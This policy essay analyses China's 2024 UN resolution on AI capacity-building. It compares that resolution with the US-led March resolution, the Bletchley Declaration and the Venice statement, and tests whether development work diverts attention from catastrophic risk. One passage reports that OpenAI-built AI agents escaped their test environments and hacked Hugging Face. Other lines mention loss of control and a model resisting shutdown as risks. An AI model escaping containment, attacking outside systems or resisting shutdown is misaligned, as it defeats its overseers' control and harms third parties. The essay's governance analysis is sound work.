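# China's 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building and the governance of catastrophic AI risk

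## What the resolution says and what a frontier-safety agenda asks for

On 1 July 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution urging states to help developing countries build and use artificial intelligence. Some critics argue that this agenda diverts attention or support from governing the catastrophic risks of advanced AI (the diversion claim). Others hold that the two efforts support each other, or can at least proceed side by side (the complementarity claim).

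Capacity-building is a term from development policy. In AI, it means helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, institutions and technology to develop, use and regulate AI. This help can range from a broadband line to a course for the officials who will write a national AI law. Most recipient countries are in the Global South, a loose name for developing countries, many of which negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77.

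Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm from AI, for example through help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The frontier-safety agenda is the set of proposals for preventing such harm through testing, risk thresholds (levels of dangerous capability at which stricter rules apply), incident reporting, and agreements among the states and companies that build frontier AI.

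Six months of consultations before a 2026 UN session on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first.

### How the Assembly adopted the text

The draft had 28 sponsors when the UN issued it on 25 June 2024. China's co-sponsors included Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan, but no Western states. By the day of adoption, more than 140 countries had sponsored it, according to the sponsor record of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The later sponsors included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Russia and most of the European Union, but India did not sponsor it.

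The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the United Nations press account *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. This means that no state insisted on a vote, but it does not show that all 193 members supported every clause. General Assembly resolutions are also not legally binding. Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called this one "largely symbolic" and said its importance lay in the contest between Beijing and Washington to write the rules for AI.

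Despite that contest, the United States and China each backed the other's resolution. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China joined the sponsors at the last minute. In July the United States joined the sponsors of China's resolution, also at the last minute, according to Zhang (2024), in *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, an article in the state-run China Daily. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reported for the Associated Press that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters the two resolutions were complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building. Whether his remark has any bearing on catastrophic risk depends on what the two texts contain.

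### What the operative paragraphs ask for

A UN resolution has a preamble, which gives the reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the requests. This one has fifteen operative paragraphs. In eleven of them, the General Assembly "encourages" or "calls upon" somebody to act, but it doesn't specify a sum of money anywhere in the resolution.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly encourages the international community to increase finance and technical assistance for developing countries, and encourages all member states to include AI in their national development plans. Paragraph 10 brings in international financial institutions, but only "within their respective mandates and resources", so the resolution itself creates no fund. Paragraph 4 covers the prerequisites for using AI, above all digital connectivity.

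Paragraph 5 contains the most practical list: policy exchanges, personnel training, joint research laboratories, AI capacity-building centres, courses, seminars and workshops. It also includes the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". This means the owner of a technology has to consent to the conditions of the transfer, so no company has to hand over a model or a chip design. The preamble adds respect for intellectual property rights.

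In paragraph 6 of the July resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days before the adoption, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing, and Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The clause's wording, however, came almost unchanged from the resolution that the United States had led in March, in which the Assembly only recognised a need for more collaboration toward such an environment.

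In paragraph 7, the Assembly encourages states to consider "the benefits and risks" when they scale up digital solutions such as open-source AI. The closest equivalent at the frontier is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In the same paragraph, the Assembly asks for many languages in the training data of large language models, measures against algorithmic bias, and fair competition in the AI market.

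The resolution describes a narrower role for the UN than its sponsor did. Fu said that China wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance. In paragraph 12, however, the Assembly supports the UN's "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation", which is a different role and one the UN has had for much longer. The preamble and paragraph 13 also favour the meaningful participation of developing countries in international AI processes, and the preamble expressly includes forums on governance.

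The last paragraph is the only one that gives a specific office a task and a date. In it, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, and to make recommendations. The resolution creates no new institution, but China later introduced its own initiatives, including an action plan in September 2024 and the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

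### How the resolution treats risk

The word "risk" appears four times in the resolution, always in general terms. In the preamble, the Assembly recognises that the "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI could pose "potential risks and challenges", such as when AI lacks adequate safeguards or is used in ways inconsistent with international law. The preamble later mentions the potential risks of open-source software and open models alongside their benefits. Paragraph 1 lists the aims as harnessing the benefits of AI, "minimizing its risks" and speeding progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. The fourth use is in paragraph 7's advice on open-source AI.

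The preamble also stresses that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Assembly defines such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and as respecting human rights and international law. This definition is broader and less strict than one based on tests for dangerous capabilities, which readers from AI safety research may expect. The resolution mentions evaluation and testing only as two stages in a list that runs from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and it does not specify what to test for.

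The preamble limits the resolution to "the non-military domain", so it does not cover autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command. Fu told reporters that military AI was also very important and that China broadly supported a separate Assembly resolution on it.

The full text does not mention catastrophic risk, frontier models, risk thresholds or loss of human control. It has no provision on biological weapons or cyberattacks and places no special duty on the companies that build the most capable systems. The harms it specifies are a widening gap between countries and discrimination by algorithms. The phrase "minimizing its risks" is broad enough to cover a catastrophe, but a government could comply with the whole resolution without doing anything to prevent one.

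By itself, this omission is weak evidence for the diversion claim, because a resolution on development assistance has no particular reason to discuss bioweapons. The omission would be stronger evidence if the American resolution of March 2024 had covered what the Chinese one leaves out.

### The March 2024 resolution on the same points

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), adopted in March 2024, contains the same phrase about improper or malicious use as China's July resolution, whose drafters evidently copied it. Unlike the July preamble, the March preamble also states that such use can set back sustainable development, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, undermine information integrity, undercut human rights and privacy, and raise the risk of accidents and "compound threats from malicious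 actors". The reference to compound threats is the closest either resolution comes to catastrophic risk.

The larger difference is in paragraph 6 of the March text, which has seventeen sub-paragraphs on promoting trustworthy AI. Several of them resemble items on a frontier-safety list:

- Sub-paragraph (b) encourages states to promote the evaluation and testing of systems, and the mitigation of their risks, before deployment.
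- Sub-paragraph (c) is about channels through which users and third parties can report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents.
- Sub-paragraphs (e) and (f) deal with risk monitoring and with safeguards, including physical security and the security of the AI systems themselves.
- Sub-paragraph (n) favours sharing information on risks, including those of "advanced artificial intelligence systems".

The July resolution has no counterpart to any of these, although its preamble reaffirms the March resolution and so leaves them in place. Those provisions are also weaker than they appear, because the March resolution does not define "advanced" and sets no capability level that triggers a test. Sub-paragraph (k) promotes human oversight, but its examples are the review of automated decisions and redress for the people they harm. These examples fit a bank customer refused a loan by an algorithm better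 than a loss-of-control case such as a model that resists shutdown.

The two texts are similar on most other points. Both leave out military AI and begin their operative part by resolving to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". In March the Assembly had already asked for technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, in a paragraph with seven sub-paragraphs on assistance to developing countries, and had raised the scaling up of open-source AI. The March text is firmer on human rights. The Assembly called on states in March to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, while the July text has only a general call for respect for human rights. Critics have reason to object to that difference, but it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

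The March resolution was mainly about development, with a substantial list of general good practice attached, so it was not a frontier-safety text either. Its American sponsors presented it in much the same way. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that it "squarely addresses the priorities of many developing countries", and gave AI capacity-building as an example. The resolution took this form partly because of how the United States assembled its majority. American diplomats took comments from 120 countries, and Axios' *Scoop* reported that developing countries obtained new language on threats to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), says that the resolution's distinctive feature is the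 link between AI and sustainable development, and that the resolution neither creates rules nor starts a process toward a binding instrument.

American officials did mention catastrophic risks when they discussed the resolution, but none of that language appears in the resolution itself. Vice President Kamala Harris, welcoming the adoption, spoke of a spectrum of risk that began with "catastrophic risks to all of humanity". The US representative who introduced the draft referred to "existential challenges", though the danger she dwelt on, as summarized in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, was AI-generated content in an election year.

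Fu's remark therefore describes the two documents fairly, but it lends little support to the complementarity claim because it shows only that two development-minded resolutions are compatible. Testing the claim requires comparing capacity-building with a text about catastrophic risk.

### Bletchley and Venice

Governments had agreed on such a text in November 2023, eight months before the Chinese resolution. At the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. It attributes the danger to deliberate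 misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", whereas neither UN resolution uses the word "catastrophic".

The Bletchley Declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, to be met through testing, evaluations and other measures, and encourages them to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities. The governments made lighter commitments, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, and support an international research network. The declaration sets no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, so it addresses frontier safety but has little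 force. One lasting result is a series of scientific assessments that the summit nations mandated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the most recent and includes contributions from more than 100 experts.

The Bletchley Declaration also welcomes policies that could help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building". The governments there saw no contradiction in including both frontier safety and capacity-building, and 26 of the 28 countries, all but India and the Philippines, later co-sponsored the Chinese resolution. This supports the complementarity claim only mildly, because signing a non-binding text commits a government to little, and the diversion claim is about where governments spend their time and money afterwards.

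Scientists proposed a fuller programme. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Western and Chinese researchers, and held their third meeting in Venice in September 2024. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, and the participants and signatories included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and its American competitor Anthropic. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts from the premise that loss of human control or malicious use of advanced AI could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and that the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist. It proposes three processes.

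**Emergency preparedness.** Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks at home. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure that states adopt minimum measures: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans, and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. In time, access to markets could depend on compliance with global standards.

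Under a safety assurance framework, scientists and states would first agree on red lines that no AI system may cross, and then on early-warning thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that could convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and a state could forbid further training or deployment until experts had approved. Monitoring would continue after release, because systems that interact with each other and with users may behave in ways that earlier tests didn't reveal.

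Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into global funds for independent research on AI safety and verification. These funds should grow to a significant fraction of worldwide spending on AI research and development. Much of the research would develop ways for states to check developers' safety claims, and eventually those of other states, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips.

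The Venice statement is not binding, and no government signed it. It sets out a frontier-safety agenda in concrete steps, and neither UN resolution contains much of that agenda. Its demands apply mainly to a few companies and the states that can regulate them, whereas the Chinese resolution makes requests of nearly everyone and comes from the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. That seat matters to many countries. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

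| Text | What it asks for | Of whom | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building resolution, July 2024 | Finance, training, technical assistance, technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, a non-discriminatory business environment | All states, developed ones above all; UN agencies; international financial institutions | UN General Assembly, 193 members |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safety testing and transparency for frontier AI, shared science, risk-based national policies | Frontier developers; the governments at the summit | Summit of 28 countries and the EU |
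| Venice statement, September 2024 | Registration and incident reporting, thresholds with safety cases and audits, verification research | States and their safety authorities; frontier developers; research funders | Meeting of scientists, which proposes a new international body |

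## The argument that capacity-building diverts attention from catastrophic risk

The diversion claim is about cause and effect, so gaps in the resolution's text cannot prove it. Its defenders have to show that governments would have done more about catastrophic risk if China had never promoted capacity-building. This could have happened in four ways. Diplomats may have spent scarce time on development. Talks may have moved from small safety summits to the UN, where 193 states can usually agree only on weak texts. Developing countries may have come to see safety rules as a burden that rich states impose on them. Finally, more people could misuse capable open-weight models if capacity-building spreads them, though this has little to do with attention.

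### What critics of China's policy fear

Much of the published criticism is not about catastrophic risk. In July 2024, the month of the resolution, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a private workshop on US-China technology competition in the Global South. According to *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen, 2024), participants said that China "largely decouples the capacity-building conversation from the governance conversation". Dohmen describes China as sidelining discussions on ethical standards, and the norms at risk are privacy, transparency and accountability, so this criticism resembles the diversion claim but concerns different risks. The workshop's rules forbade identifying the speakers, so readers can't tell who held this view or how many agreed.

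In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande explain China's UN policy as a bid for influence. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to blunt American leadership in AI and gain soft power, especially while the United States withdraws. They may well be right about the motive, but a government can seek influence through good safety policy as easily as through bad, so the motive is little evidence of how the policy affects catastrophic risk.

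In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) sees an effort to legitimise state control of technology. One of Basu's examples is a Chinese language model that censors content about the right to protest wherever someone deploys it.

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia co-chair, did not exist when the 2024 resolution was tabled, so Basu is wrong to write that the group tabled it. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) quotes a December 2024 speech in which Fu Cong said that China promoted the founding of the group after the Assembly adopted the resolution. Basu's mistake makes the resolution look like the work of an organised bloc of eighty members, when the draft had 28 sponsors.

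Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see the main danger as commercial in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They expect Chinese standards to help Chinese companies export their models and to raise costs for American companies. They mention the security risks of open-weight models only briefly.

These critics mostly fear the loss of ethical standards, rights or American influence. None of them sets out the argument that capacity-building draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Dohmen comes closest, by counting the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits among the American governance efforts that China's agenda competes with. Anyone making the argument has to assemble it from observations that these writers made for other purposes.

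### Competition for diplomats' time

A foreign ministry has only a few people who understand AI. If they spend a month negotiating training centres, they cannot spend that month on incident reporting. The argument assumes that attention is roughly fixed, that capacity-building uses up a good part of it, and that this attention would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło provide the best numbers on what Chinese diplomats talk about. They collected 794 of the diplomats' UN speeches from 2024 and 2025, labelled passages by theme, and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as another theme. Development accounted for 40% of these pairings, governance for 29% and security for 13%. Their security category includes cybersecurity and data protection, so catastrophic risk must account for less than 13%. Governments in general seem to have similar priorities,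 since they were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the UN consultations of 2026.

Neither finding shows that attention to capacity-building reduced attention to catastrophic risk. The speech count has no baseline from before 2024, when Chinese diplomats may have mentioned catastrophic risk just as rarely. A ranking of priorities also doesn't show whether a government that spent less time on capacity-building would spend more on catastrophic risk. The argument assumes a fixed supply of attention. According to Dohmen's workshop participants, China makes the same assumption when it complains that Western-style governance "takes the focus away from capacity building".

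That assumption fits the record poorly. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Incidents like this one can draw more attention to AI's risks than any agenda had planned.

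The UN has also discussed the two subjects in separate bodies. In September 2025, speakers told the Security Council that misused or weaponised AI could pose an existential threat, as the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* records. The next day, delegates to the General Assembly discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

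It is also doubtful that time spent on capacity-building would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk. Officials from the 118 countries outside the main non-UN initiatives usually have no seat at frontier-safety negotiations, so attending a Chinese training seminar does not take them away from one. The argument is more plausible for small delegations with only one or two people to follow both subjects, but those delegations rarely decide how OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory tests its models.

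### From small summits to the UN

A different version of the argument concerns the forum. It has four steps:

1. A small group of states with advanced AI industries could have agreed on strong safety rules.
2. China's agenda moved the discussion from that group to the UN.
3. Texts that need the consent of 193 states come out weaker.
4. Governments did not keep the smaller talks going in parallel.

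The claim about weak texts has good support. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Caroli and Mande call the result a "minimum common denominator" that reflects continuing disagreement on substance. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the new bodies as "mostly powerless" because they cannot enforce anything, exclude military AI and depend on voluntary funding, some of it potentially from technology companies. It also raises the question of whether such institutions could warn of a looming AI catastrophe or broker the cooperation needed to prevent one. Of these commentaries, it comes closest to expressing a worry about catastrophic risk itself, though it criticises the UN's design and not the capacity-building agenda.

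There is some evidence that China prefers the UN to the smaller AI summits. Dohmen reports that it promoted its ideas through the Group of 77 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, while refusing to sign agreements at the 2024 Seoul AI Safety Summit. At the UN in 2025, China warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". But China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and signed the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, so it did not abandon the summits for the UN.

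The first step of the argument is weaker. A small forum does not guarantee a strong text, since the Bletchley Declaration came from one and contains only light commitments. How much is lost by leaving such a forum depends on what it would have produced.

The AI summits did move away from safety. Bletchley in 2023 was a safety summit, Paris in February 2025 was an "action" summit, and New Delhi in 2026 was an "impact" summit. Caroli and Mande saw the Paris declaration as part of a wider shift toward making AI benefit the many and not only the few, and they expected New Delhi to reinforce it. This shift is close to the priorities of the Chinese resolution, but the timing alone doesn't show that the resolution caused it.

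France and India hosted the summits, which weakens that conclusion, because neither follows China's lead on AI policy and India did not even sponsor the resolution. The United States pushed in the same direction for its own reasons. In Paris, as Basu recounts, Vice President JD Vance made clear that the priority was to win the AI race and that concerns about safety were a hindrance. The United States then declined to sign the declaration. In New Delhi, the American delegation promoted the "American AI stack", meaning American chips, models and the layers between them. Chinese influence is a less likely explanation than most governments' desire for the economic gains from AI, which shaped both the resolution and the later summits.

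Chatham House also partly defends the UN, arguing that non-binding norms can still be powerful and that a universal forum can provide the setting for smaller side talks. Not all UN negotiations involve all 193 member states. The Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a veto, and France convened the September 2026 meeting on frontier AI while it held the Council's presidency.

### Safety rules as a cost that rich states impose

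According to Dohmen's participants, China tells developing countries that Western-style governance raises regulatory costs and creates barriers to entry. If their governments believe this, they may oppose frontier-safety rules too, and a bloc of more than a hundred states could then stall any global agreement. This would also require their suspicion of Western regulation in general to extend to measures against catastrophe.

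China's diplomats repeat Xi Jinping's message to the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that AI must not become "a game for rich countries and the rich", but their specific complaints are mostly about trade. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard" at the Security Council in 2025, which Caroli and Mande took as a clear reference to American export controls. A government can oppose restrictions on chips and still want the models that run on them to be tested.

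Most frontier-safety measures would place little direct burden on developing countries, since a developer in California or Hangzhou would have to write the safety case, not a health ministry in Ghana. The indirect effects could be larger. Tests might delay a model's release, or a developer might keep its weights private. The scientists who met in Venice also suggested that access to markets could eventually depend on compliance with global standards, which would look very much like a barrier to entry. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by a Geneva security institute, India and many countries of the Global South judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. Suspicion is therefore most likely to spread to safety rules that restrict access.

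Basu finds that developing countries have not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push, even though they use Chinese AI products selectively and attend the seminars. Many will consider the Chinese approach but also see value in human rights safeguards. This is the best available reply, but it is incomplete because Basu writes about state control of AI, not pre-release testing or incident reports.

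The suspicion also has sources other than China, since governments can see for themselves any disadvantages the rules create. CSIS's *An Open Door*, a 2025 paper on AI in the Global South, notes that the principles G7 countries commonly promote rest on assumptions from the Global North, and that developing countries fear a new "digital colonialism" if they cannot adapt models to their own needs. Even Dohmen's participants conceded that American governance requirements might make American companies less competitive in these markets.

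By 2026 Washington was making much the same argument as Beijing, that rules hold back growth. In June, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a meeting of partner countries that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A minister who hears this argument from both governments would probably have heard it without the 2024 resolution.

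### Open-weight models and misuse

The argument about open-weight models would hold even if diplomats gave catastrophic risk their full attention. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If capacity-building spreads models that can seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, it increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe.

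Dohmen's participants said that China was offering model weights to every country so that each could develop frontier systems on its own. At a CSIS roundtable in autumn 2024, critics of open models warned that malicious actors could use them for deepfakes and more advanced cyberattacks. CSIS adds that rivals can exploit open models too, citing a potential military tool developed in China and based on Meta's Llama. The example supports the worry about openness, but it is an odd one to use against China's capacity-building, since Llama's weights came from the United States.

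Supporters of open models replied that closed systems would not stop many of the worst actors. This argument holds for intelligence agencies and skilled criminal groups, which can steal weights or find other ways in. It is weaker for people with harmful intentions and little skill, who may give up when access is restricted and who are a large part of the concern about biological weapons. Supporters also argued that more developers can examine an open system and find its flaws. This is a stronger argument for ordinary software bugs than for misuse, because finding a flaw does not fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

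Companies publish model weights for commercial reasons, and anyone with an internet connection can download them without a UN programme. The resolution asks states only to consider the benefits and risks of open-source AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 goes further and promotes American open models as the global standard. Capacity-building mostly adds skill and computing power. A course for agricultural officials adds very little risk. A national computing centre and engineers who know how to retrain large models add somewhat more, but they help defenders as well as attackers.

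In 2025 CSIS reported an estimate that open models trailed closed ones by about 15 months, and in late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. This lag gives defenders time to prepare, but once a closed model can give serious help with a weapon, an open one is likely to do the same later. The obvious remedy is to test a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer publishes the weights. Only a few developers would have to do this, and it would not affect most capacity-building work, such as training, connectivity and technical assistance.

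### The American refusal as a rival explanation

The attention and forum arguments both start from the fact that governments have agreed on little at the UN about frontier AI. American policy explains much of this, independently of the Chinese resolution. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States would not accept "centralized control and global governance" of AI by any international body, the Arms Control Association reported. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Caroli and Mande write that the United States was alone in pushing back, and that meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology.

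China's agenda at the UN may have contributed indirectly by giving Washington one more reason to stay away. The AI Action Plan criticizes growing Chinese influence in international bodies and makes countering it a policy goal. But the plan also objects to "burdensome regulations" and to "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and those objections would remain even if China had never sponsored a resolution. Washington also did not give up development work to concentrate on safety, or the reverse. In early 2026, as Basu notes, it withdrew from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a cybersecurity capacity-building body.

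The American position changed in 2026, but only outside the UN. In May, according to the GCSP article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In June, President Trump issued an order that rejected mandatory licensing and told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release.

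On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Kratsios answered that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, judged that the administration was nearly alone in this view and that even Xi offered a contrast.

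Days later, the same administration agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

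These are mostly statements of intent, and an alert channel falls far short of thresholds and audits. They still count against the diversion claim, because China discussed incident reporting and testing with its main rival without giving up its development agenda at the UN. But they also support one part of the claim, because the two governments held their practical discussions of frontier risk bilaterally rather than through the UN.

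## The argument that capacity-building and catastrophic-risk governance support each other

The argument has two versions. In the safety-capacity version, helping a country with AI includes helping it with safety: regulators, people who can test models, incident-response teams and secure biological laboratories. In the division-of-labour version, the UN handles international development, while the few states that build frontier AI agree among themselves on how to deal with its dangers.

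The safety-capacity version of the argument holds only if work in countries without frontier developers reduces catastrophic risk, and the division-of-labour version holds only if the frontier states, including China, address that risk elsewhere. The two versions are also in tension, because the first gives every country a part in preventing a catastrophe while the second leaves most countries out.

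### AI safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can shut others out of it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else, as with a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI safety. If a laboratory learns how to keep its models under control, people everywhere are safer, whether or not their governments paid for the research. The paper's sixteen authors include Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, two members of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and scholars from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities.

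Public goods tend to be underfunded. A company pays the full cost of making its models safe but gets only part of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for the world. A government that expects others to pay has the same incentive to underspend. This is a reason for public funding and coordination, but not yet for capacity-building in particular.

Blomquist and colleagues worry most about who is responsible for safety. If everyone is, the companies and states that create most of the danger can avoid accountability. But giving the job to those companies and states alone lets a few people decide for the world, and developing countries may see the resulting rules as limiting their growth. Climate negotiators faced a similar problem and settled on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state has duties but not the same ones. An equivalent for AI might require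 safety cases from developers in the United States and China, and ask Kenya for laboratory security and a contact point for incidents. Blomquist and colleagues recommend no specific policy, but they want any global framework to include capacity-building and the transfer of knowledge.

Alignment research and methods for supervising very capable models can also make models more capable, so a state may refuse to share them with rivals. Testing protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities, so a course for officials from a hundred countries could cover them without giving away much that a rival would want.

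### When the least protected state matters most

Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways that effort can turn into protection. Contributions may add up, as they did when countries cut the gases that destroy the ozone layer. A single breakthrough, such as a way to prove that a system will behave as its designers intended, may serve everyone. Or the least protected place may determine how well everyone is protected, as when a disease spreads from the one country that failed to spot it. Capacity-building matters most in this last case, which economists call the weakest link.

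An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five states guard their biological laboratories and check orders for synthetic DNA. On a scale from 0 to 100, states A to E make efforts of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20. Anyone who wants a dangerous pathogen will go to E, and an outbreak that starts there will reach the others. Protection for all five therefore equals the lowest score:

min(90, 80, 70, 60, 20) = 20

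A donor has enough money to raise one state's effort by 30 points. Spending it in E raises protection for all five states from 20 to 50, while spending it in C raises C's effort from 70 to 100 but leaves everyone's protection at 20. Helping E alone could raise protection no higher than 60, because D would then be the weakest state.

Now suppose that the danger comes from two frontier developers, one in A and one in B, which might lose control of a model. In a given year, A's developer has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has a 6% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

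1 − (0.96 × 0.94) = 9.8%

Spending the same money in E would not change the chance of a catastrophe, but it might help E cope afterwards. If E would suffer a fifth of the damage and better preparation would prevent a tenth of that share, the expected damage to the five states would fall by 2%. If the donor instead paid for testing that halved the risk at B's developer, the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 6.9% and the expected damage by about 30%.

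| Where the donor spends the money (invented figures) | Protection against a pathogen, out of 100 | Yearly chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20 | 9.8% |
| Laboratories and responders in E | 50 | 9.8% |
| Testing at B's developer | 20 | 6.9% |

Defenders of the safety-capacity version are right about biological risk. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also argues that some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be global. The critics are right about loss of control as long as only a few companies can build the models that might escape. Cyberattacks are an intermediate case because a hospital's defences mainly protect that hospital, but attackers can also use badly defended computers in one country to reach another.

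Loss of control could become more of a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues mention "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If dangerous models become cheaper to build, more states will have someone who can build one. Capacity-building could then increase the risk as well as reduce it, because a country that receives a large computing centre but no regulator becomes a new weak link.

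### Safety standards inside development aid

The Chinese resolution sets no safety standard for the assistance it requests. A donor could comply with it fully by paying for E's computing centre and ignoring E's laboratories.

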